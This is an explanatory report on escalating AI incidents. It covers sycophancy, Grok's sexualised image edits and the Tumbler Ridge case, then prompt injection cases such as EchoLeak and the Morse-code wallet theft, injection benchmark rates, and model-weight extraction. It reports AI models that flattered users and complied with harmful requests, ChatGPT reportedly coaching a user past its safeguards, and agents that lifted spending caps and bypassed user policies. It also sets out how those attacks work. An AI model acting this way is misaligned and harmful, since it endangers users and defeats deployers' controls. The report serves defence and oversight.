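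Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, as did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no pre-launch evaluation for it. The company had to decide whether to withhold the update because of the testers' unease alone, and it chose to launch. It later called this "the wrong call" but didn't name the person or committee that made it.

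User approval was a poor guide here because it may have helped cause the fault. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Complaint counts would also have been a poor guide, since users who enjoy being agreed with are unlikely to complain.

Once the update was live, OpenAI responded fairly quickly. Staff watched the early signals over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began fully rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It was sensible to apply the quick, partial remedy before the slower, complete one. But the testers had raised their doubts before the full rollout, when acting on them would only have delayed the update.

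OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. That is close to an escalation trigger, but it doesn't specify how much concern is enough or who decides. A company copying this policy could require an executive who isn't responsible for the launch date to decide, and record the reasons, whenever two testers object independently.

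When a fault is already live, staff should estimate how many people have encountered it and what share of them it might harm, then multiply the two and base the escalation decision on the result. They shouldn't wait for an exact count. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

### A fault confined to one group

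Averages can hide a serious fault. Suppose 2% of the retailer's customers write in Polish, and an update raises the share of wrong answers they get from 1% to 20%. The rate for all customers rises only from 1% to 1.38%, which looks like normal weekly variation. Staff will find the fault only if they measure each group separately. Sorting complaints by group also helps, but sometimes the people harmed aren't customers and have no account to complain from.

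That was true of many women whose photographs users altered with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X, his social network, can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, and late that month users found they could have Grok undress people in other users' photographs. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed over 20,000 images Grok had generated. According to Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, 53% of the images of people showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similar, and 81% of those individuals appeared to be women. About 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger.

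Estimates of the total vary. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the center classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The New York Times (2026) estimated at least 1.8 million, counting only images of women. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the center also estimated that 23,000 images showed children. That estimate rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 18,000 and 28,000. The uncertainty hardly matters for escalation, because a single sexualised image of a child is grave enough that it should have triggered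 it.

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, found that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. But X's safety teams struggled to work out which team at xAI to tell, and xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Much of this comes from anonymous former employees, and neither Musk nor xAI responded to the Post's detailed questions.

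Neither investigation identifies a formal decision to accept the risk, though both point towards Musk. One of Gold's sources describes a meeting shortly before the surge at which Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator. Around the same time, three senior safety staff announced they were leaving. Because the owner opposed restrictions, a warning to management was unlikely to have any effect unless some other body could act on it. This is a good reason for an automatic trigger to reach directors who don't report to the chief executive.

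On 1 January 2026 a user complained publicly that the feature had no proper protection for children, and an xAI employee replied that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Two days later X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. DW reports that the block covers all users, including paying ones.

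The block didn't cover every route to the model. Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement and found that its public account no longer produced as many sexualised images. The chatbot still made them, even when the reporters warned that the subjects hadn't consented, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. After any fix, staff should repeat the harmful requests, with varied wording, through every app and account that reaches the model. Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each stage of a repair, because one clean test is weak evidence that the fix worked.

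X's formal risk assessments would not have alerted anyone. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports under the Act assessed Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". The European Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026. Ofcom announced in October that it had gathered its evidence and would determine whether X had complied with its duties, but it had not yet issued a provisional finding.

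### Danger from the user

Sometimes what the user writes matters more than the model's answer, because it reveals a plan to hurt someone. The company can't rely on complaints to find these cases, because usually only the user and the company can see the chat, the user won't report himself, and the intended victims don't know the chat exists.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had discussed scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees looked at the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian law enforcement, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and the company banned the account. Edelson is a law firm that has called on OpenAI to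 disclose what it knew, so it isn't neutral, but ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of the same internal debate.

On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the user's mother and half-brother, five pupils and an education assistant. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, a spokesperson confirmed in Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. DW reports that Sam Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police earlier.

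OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

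O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so at least some of it probably came before the attack. She doesn't say whether OpenAI rechecked the accounts it had already banned. A company that loosens a threshold like this should apply the new version to cases the old one rejected, starting with those reviewers disagreed on.

The case also shows that escalating a danger to senior staff can't depend only on a named victim, a method or a date. If a trained reviewer recommends calling the police and a manager refuses, the board's duty director should hear of the refusal the same day. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that roughly this happened at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* summarises the province's claims that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leaders declined.

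The magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker on getting round its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. If that is right, staff should have treated the conversation as a seriously harmful output as well as a warning about the user. The chat logs may show whether the report is right, and OpenAI has lost a bid to keep them secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

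### When to call the police

The threshold for reporting a worrying chat to the police should be higher than the one for telling the board. Telling a director takes a little of the company's time, but calling the police can bring armed officers to the door of someone who was writing a crime novel. OpenAI gave a similar warning after the attack, saying that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

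A broader objection concerns privacy. Adevărul's *ChatGPT ar trebui să citească și să analizeze conversațiile referitoare la violență*, a Romanian legal column, takes British Columbia's position to imply that an AI company should monitor all its users' conversations for potential dangers. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, and some would stop if they thought the police might read what they wrote. Those with violent plans could avoid monitoring by switching to a model that runs on their own computer.

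Suppose that ChatGPT has 500 million weekly users, that 500 of them are planning serious violence, and that an automated monitor flags 90% of those 500 along with 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 450 dangerous people and about 500,000 harmless ones, so referring every flag to the police would be absurd. Now suppose that human reviewers clear 99% of the harmless users and keep 90% of the dangerous ones. About 5,400 people remain flagged, of whom 405, or one in 13, are dangerous. Whether a dozen needless police visits are justified by one that might prevent a killing is a moral question on which reasonable people will disagree. The answer also depends on how often a visit would prevent anything. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports British Columbia's claim that "one telephone call" could have prevented the tragedy, but nobody knows what the police would have found in June 2025.

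Privacy is a strong objection to new monitoring but a much weaker one in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had already read the chats and had to decide whether to act on what they knew. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the EU and the US allowed the company to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but did not require it to.

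The best compromise is probably to keep "credible" in the threshold and drop "imminent". The attack came eight months after the ban, so a strict test of imminence could have ruled out a referral even if the reviewers had been certain of the danger. Imminence should instead determine how the company makes the referral. The company should call emergency services if someone may be hurt today, and otherwise report the case to a police threat-assessment team. To limit the intrusion, a person should review every case before referral, and the company should hand over only the relevant messages and publish how many referrals it makes.

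The courts may still impose a different answer. Tom's Hardware reports 37 other US lawsuits over the attack, and Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss claims by victims and families. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September 2026.

Deployers need their own rule because they may know more about the user than the provider does. If a customer tells the furniture retailer's assistant that he is going to hurt his former partner, the provider may see only the text, while the retailer has his name and may have her address from an old delivery.

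## Prompt injection: from attempt to compromise

Someone can misuse the retailer's assistant without opening the chat, unlike the customer who types a threat against his former partner. If the assistant reads product reviews, an attacker can put an instruction in a review of a bookcase and wait for another customer to ask about that product. Anyone can try a prompt injection like this with almost no effort, and most attempts do no harm, so escalation should depend on how far an attempt got.

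### Why a model obeys a web page

David C compares prompt injection with an older flaw in websites in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. Many sites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. In the 1990s attackers learned to type pieces of SQL into web forms, and the database ran them as commands. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from what the visitor typed, so the database never runs the visitor's text.

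Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, which process the retailer's instructions and the review as one text. The model is trained to carry out requests, and a request in a review looks much like one from the retailer. Developers can label the review as data and train the model to prioritise the retailer's instructions. These measures make the model less likely to obey a request in the review, but they don't guarantee that it won't.

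David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into doing something the outsider lacks the power to do. On this view, the damage an injection can do depends on the powers the company gave the agent.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker writes directly to the model, as the customer who claimed to be the delivery manager did. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives a real example, in which a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, used a short request to get Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its standing instructions.

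In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will read later, and a user unknowingly triggers the attack. Blue41, a company that sells security for AI agents, found that the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, was vulnerable to this. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes sending a customer €0.02 with an instruction in the payment's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description, and the instruction could make it show the customer a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The case study advertises Blue41's services, but the attack it describes required only a bank transfer.

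Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that the user gets the model to break its own rules, usually the safety rules its provider trained into it. According to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*, criminals told several models that they were an authorised red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The account comes from the security firm Straiker, and nobody has independently verified it across all the alleged targets.

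The distinction affects who can respond. A jailbreaker controls his own agent, so there may be no deployer to disconnect it, and the provider has to act. In the bank case, Anthropic reportedly revoked the credential the attackers were using. The deployer can disconnect the agent in both kinds of injection, whether the user is a victim (indirect) or an attacker seeking powers that belong to the deployer (direct).

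Writers often blur the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak". *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists a well-known role-playing jailbreak among its examples of prompt injection, and a single message can be both. Responders don't have to decide which term applies first. If the model only produced forbidden text, they can apply the triggers for harmful outputs, but if it used a tool, they should find out what the tool did.

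### How far the attack got

Suppose the planted review tells the retailer's assistant to look up the customer's address and send it to an outside website. When a customer asks about the bookcase, the review enters the model's context. The model may then follow the instruction and request a lookup that the customer never wanted. If the database returns the record, a tool has acted, and if the address then reaches the outside website, data has moved.

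The table below is a synthesis that lists whom to notify at each stage, depending on the agent's powers. An agent has broad powers here if it has any of the high privileges named in the automatic trigger for injected instructions, such as moving money or deleting records, or if it can both read private data and send data out.

| How far it got | What the logs show | Agent with narrow powers | Agent with broad powers |
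|---|---|---|---|
| Text arrived | A filter flags a page, email or message | Count it and block the source | Count it and block the source |
| The model followed it | The agent requested a tool the user had no reason to want, and the software refused | Response team, next working day | Response team at once |
| A tool acted | A completed call that the user didn't ask for | Response team at once | Response team and board at once |
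| Data or money moved | An outgoing message, upload or payment | Board at once, because nobody thought this was possible | Board at once |

Injected text that the system received but didn't act on needs no escalation, because anyone can put such text in a review. Staff should still remove it, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises companies to block the malicious document, link or email so that the system can't retrieve it again. A run of failed tool calls deserves more attention, since David C expects attackers to need several tries to perfect an attack, and the failures may be the earliest sign of one.

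If the model followed the injected instructions but the software blocked the request, the company has had a near miss. The response team should see it because the model failed to resist the injection and the same review may affect the next customer. The board can read about it in the regular report.

If an AI system has broad powers, the company should tell its board as soon as a tool has acted on an injected instruction, even if nobody has found a loss, because staff may need hours to work out what data has left the company. If the company waited for proof that data had moved, the board would hear too late for anyone to get it back.

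The agent's own warning can also come too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test in which researchers at Salt Labs emailed disguised instructions to Manus, an agent with access to a Gmail inbox. Manus warned its owner about the email only after running the researchers' code. The company behind Manus has since fixed that route. Such a warning should automatically suspend the agent's tools, before anyone reads it.

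Powers to read and send are easy to underestimate. The programmer Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" to describe a system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to get data out. Even a chat window that loads pictures from the internet can provide the way out. A power can also be more limited than it sounds. If the retailer's payment software limits the assistant's refunds to £500 a day in total, whatever the model requests, the response team can handle an injected refund on its own.

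The Bunq case doesn't fit these stages neatly, because the assistant could cause harm just by answering, without using a tool to send anything. A customer who believed the phishing message might transfer the money himself, and the bank would log an ordinary payment. So when an injected instruction produces a message asking a customer for money or a password, the company should treat it as though the assistant had used a tool.

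### Why an alert is not enough

Real compromises are rare, so if a company instead sent every detected injection straight to the board, most of the alarms would be false, as with the flagged chats about violence.

Suppose a detector examines a million sessions, and attackers have compromised 10 of them. It catches 95% of the compromised sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. (These figures are invented.) The result is

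- real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are real: 9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.94%.

More than 99 in 100 alerts are false, even though the detector wrongly flags only one clean session in a thousand. For at least half of its alerts to be real, it could flag no more than about one clean session in 105,000. An alert counts as false here if there was no compromise, so some of the false alerts may well be genuine attempts that failed.

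The software can contain a single session by suspending its tools as soon as the alert arrives, which annoys only one customer. In the earlier calculation, containment raised the level of suspicion that justified telling the board from 1% to 20%. The 0.94% here is just under the first threshold and far below the second, so staff need more evidence before they call a director.

The tool log is the best place to look for corroboration. The Isle of Man centre wants each call's entry to include its parameters, its target, whether a person approved it, whether it succeeded and how much data came back. An alert is corroborated if the log shows a completed action that matches the suspicious text and that the user didn't request. Suppose this check corroborates 95% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about nine real alerts and ten false ones, so 47% of the corroborated alerts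 are real, and the board should hear of them.

That figure assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If unusual but honest customers tend to trigger false alarms in both, the share will be lower. Checking alerts also has to be largely automatic, because staff would need about 170 hours to check a thousand alerts at ten minutes each. Since the detector misses one compromise in 20, staff should also search the tool logs for odd actions where there was no alert.

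Corroboration works only if the log covers the place where the action happened. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes *Shadowleak*, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A crafted email made the feature collect sensitive data from a connected Gmail inbox and send it to the researchers' address. The researchers reported success every time in repeated controlled tests. The request that sent the data left from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and company network might hold no trace of it.

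The deployer therefore can't dismiss an alert about a service of this kind just because its own log is empty. It needs a contract that gives it quick access to the provider's tool records. If nobody can produce records for an agent with broad powers, the deployer can't tell how far the event has spread, which is itself a reason to tell the board. It should report the missing records once rather than report every alert.

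### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chats. They showed that an outsider could extract that material by sending an employee one email. An attack using the flaw, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), would have left customers with very little evidence to investigate.

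The attack put at risk anything Copilot could bring into its context, including internal files and messages the employee was entitled to open. It depended on the employee asking Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, but the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, and the attacker didn't need a password.

Reddy and Gujral trace the attack through four defences:

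- Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed the email, because it read like an ordinary request to a human colleague.
- The filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed a less common way of writing one.
- The employee's software loaded an image in the answer automatically, and the image's address contained the stolen data.
- A rule against contacting unapproved websites didn't stop the request, because it travelled through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allowed.

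The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image, and anyone monitoring the company's network would have seen traffic to Microsoft.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and finished in May by changing its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Customers would find this hard to check because the attack left so few signs on their side, but no one has identified a victim.

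As far as anyone knows, EchoLeak was a near miss. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to steal data from a production system, but the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests. Willison was less surprised by it because he had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products, although in those the victim had to click a link.

The severity score would have been an awkward guide for a company deciding whom to tell. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). If a customer's rules send only critical vulnerabilities to the board, whether the board was told would have depended on which rating staff looked up. A rule based on what Copilot could do gives a clear answer, because Copilot could read private data and there was a way to send it out.

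Microsoft faced the harder decision in January, when it had a working demonstration of the flaw but no complete fix. It kept the flaw quiet for about five months, which is normal practice and probably right, since an early announcement would have helped criminals find it. But without knowing about it, customers couldn't decide whether to restrict Copilot in the meantime. Under the decision rights set out earlier, the board decides whether to keep running a service with a known, serious flaw, even if no attacker has used the flaw yet.

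### A theft on X

Attackers have since stolen money. In early May 2026 someone used X to send a prompt in Morse code to two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, which had access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The agents transferred 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB out of the wallet. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000. That entry is a machine-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, but the cryptocurrency news site AMBCrypto also reports the theft and values the stolen currency at about $170,000.

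AMBCrypto adds that the attacker reportedly returned 80% to 88% of the money under public pressure, which would leave a loss of roughly $20,000 to $34,000. No official statement had fully confirmed the repayment.

This was a direct injection, and a filter for known attack phrases written in English would not have caught it. The agents had the power to send the money and accepted a stranger's instruction to do so. Neither the blockchain nor the contracts that run on it were at fault.

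A payment tool moves money as soon as it acts, so nobody could have escalated in time to stop this theft. Only a spending limit or a human approval step already in place could have prevented it. Escalation can still limit further theft, for instance by getting someone to freeze the wallet. Before connecting an agent to a payment system, companies should therefore ask how much the agent could lose before anyone responds.

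### How often attacks succeed

AI laboratories measure how well their models resist injection and publish some results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. The figures below come from Anthropic's 2026 cards. VentureBeat reported those for Claude Opus 4.6 and also covered Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browser result for Opus 5. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the comparison between companies, which uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. "Safeguards" are extra protections around the model.

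| Model and month of card | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted coding task, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent operating a screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent operating a screen, within 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser agent with extended reasoning, per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
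| Claude Opus 5, July | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |

The same model can be nearly immune to prompt injection in one setting and easy to hijack in another, as Opus 4.6 was. A deployer should look for the test that most resembles its own product and check how many attempts the test allowed, because an attacker can easily post many reviews or send many emails.

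Anthropic has clearly made progress. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Its comparisons with other companies' models are weaker evidence, because Anthropic chose to publish a table in which its own model comes first. OpenAI has published less that outsiders can compare. For its April card on GPT-5.5, it tested only attacks it already knew, and only against connectors, the links between a model and outside services.

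The browser agent could still be unsafe despite the 0% rate in 129 scenarios. By the 3 / *n* rule used earlier for false alarms, the true rate across similar scenarios could be about 2.3%, and real attackers will look for different ones. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

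The NCSC's David C writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way programmers dealt with SQL injection, because the model doesn't separate data from instructions. The Decoder notes that OpenAI made a similar admission in December. Opus 5's results came after both statements and are a fair reason to be more hopeful about how often attacks succeed. But they don't show that the model now separates data from instructions, and a company with millions of sessions will notice even a very small success rate.

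David C therefore advises companies to limit what an injection can achieve, using ordinary software that doesn't rely on the model's judgement, and to avoid language models where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He endorses a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, the retailer's assistant would lose its access to the order database while a stranger's review was in its context, and a stranger on X could not have spent from the wallet.

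An agent must not be able to change the limits placed on it. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine of them bypassed policies that users had set and lifted spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A cap that an agent can raise doesn't protect against someone who can instruct the agent, so the cap should be set in the payment system, where only a person can change it.

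## Model extraction: stolen weights and copied behaviour

Someone who hijacks the retailer's assistant is using another company's model, and loses access to it when the retailer disconnects the assistant. Some attackers want a copy they can keep. People use the term "model extraction" for three ways of getting a full or partial copy of a model.

| Method | What the attacker has at the end | What the owner can still do |
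|---|---|---|
| Weight theft: copying the model's files | The whole model, on his own machines and without the owner's filters | Nothing about the copy |
| Parameter recovery: calculating some of the weights from the model's answers | The model's internal width and perhaps its last layer | Change the interface so that he learns no more |
| Distillation: training another model on the answers | A different model that imitates some of the original's skills | Ban the accounts so that he collects no more |

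The owner can't fully undo any of these, but parameter recovery and distillation take a great many queries, so there is a chance to stop them partway. (Coaxing a model into repeating its training data or system prompt is data leakage, because the attacker doesn't get the model.)

### Stealing the files

Thieves steal weights the way they steal other files, using stolen passwords, malicious software or an employee's help. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Trade secrets aren't necessarily weights, but an employee could take either with his own login, which might not set off an alarm designed to detect intruders.

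Extortion gangs now steal AI models too. In the second quarter of 2026, attackers stole models, prompts and source code from several companies and threatened to publish them unless the companies paid, according to Google findings summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. One victim, a healthcare organisation, lost its own AI models and drug research, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*.

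A large outbound transfer is the most obvious sign that someone is stealing a model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes, so an alarm read the next morning comes too late to stop it. A thief could also avoid large transfers by sending one gigabyte an hour, and would still finish in about six days. The company should therefore add up what each destination has received over several weeks, and record every program that reads the weight files.

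Backups and planned moves to another data centre look the same on a traffic graph as the theft of model weights. The company can usually tell them apart quickly by checking who owns the destination and who authorised the copy. The on-call engineer should block the transfer before making those checks, because a late backup does very little harm.

### Calculating weights from answers

An attacker can sometimes copy a model without stealing its files. Tramèr and colleagues did this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) by sending queries to online services and studying the answers. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), the copied models included logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks, and the services included Amazon and BigML. Models at the time were much simpler than today's.

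The services made this easy by returning a confidence value with each answer. Suppose a logistic regression estimates from a person's age and income the probability *p* that he will repay a loan. It has three unknown numbers, *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*, and

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁ × age + *w*₂ × income + *b*.

Each query gives the attacker one equation of this kind, so three well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all three numbers. Tramèr and colleagues' other attacks, which didn't rely on solving equations, needed up to 100 times as many queries.

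A language model has billions of weights, and nobody has found a way to solve for all of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer, the last. Before choosing its next word, a model condenses the text into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's hidden width. The last layer turns these numbers into a score for every word in the vocabulary, which contains many more than *h* words.

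Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three words. For each query it computes two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, and its last layer gives the words the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Three queries might return (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (5, 5, 10). An outsider who sees only these scores will notice that the third score in each answer is the sum of the first two. Each answer therefore contains two independent numbers, so the width must be 2. If the answers are plotted as points in three dimensions, they all lie on one plane.

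The same is true of a real model such as LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta. It has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 8,192, so its lists of 32,000 scores all lie in a space of 8,192 dimensions. An attacker can find a model's width, *h*, by sending random prompts and checking whether each new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. After about *h* prompts, every new list is such a combination, so the number of independent lists stops rising. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, another open model, the count stopped at 2,048, its true width.

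Commercial services don't show the full list of scores, so the researchers had to rebuild it. OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five most likely words and let customers add a bias to any word's score. The researchers added a large bias to four unlikely words, which pushed them into the top five alongside the originally most likely word. If a word with a bias of 10 scored 5 points above the originally most likely word, its score without the bias was 5 points below. The researchers then repeated this with the next four words.

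"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the width and the entire last layer of ada and babbage, two old OpenAI models, for under $20. The recovered layers matched the real ones except for an unknown linear transformation, roughly a rotation and a stretch. The researchers also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they agreed not to publish. They estimated that recovering its last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version. OpenAI had given permission for the attack and confirmed the widths.

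The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, it has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the one beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the model's answers can also reveal a narrow bottleneck one layer down, if the model has one.

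OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before Carlini and colleagues published, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers list several possible defences but don't say which ones each company chose. One is to stop customers from using the bias and seeing the probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Since a provider can fix the weakness by changing its interface and has lost little, a suspected attempt at parameter recovery can stay with the security team and whoever runs the interface.

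### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one to give similar answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but doing it with somebody else's model usually breaks the provider's terms of service. The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which providers tend to hide or summarise. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that one laboratory tested 12,000 requests on Claude, each with a different trick to extract its reasoning.

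Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all described such campaigns in 2026. The February figures below come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic's September figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Google's from ITmedia, and OpenAI's from IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

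| Reported by | Accused | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Nobody named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Over 23 million, May to July |
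| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 273 in one ten-day operation | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| Google, September | Nobody named | Not given | Over 100 million prompts in one attack |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot, for a core group of accounts | Over 15,000 users | Not given |

Anthropic alleges that, in its ten-day operation, Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. If so, a business that had chosen Kimi was unknowingly sending its customers' messages to a second company, and has its own incident to assess.

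Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The evidence is specific, and some of it would be hard to explain innocently, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic's post only summarises it.

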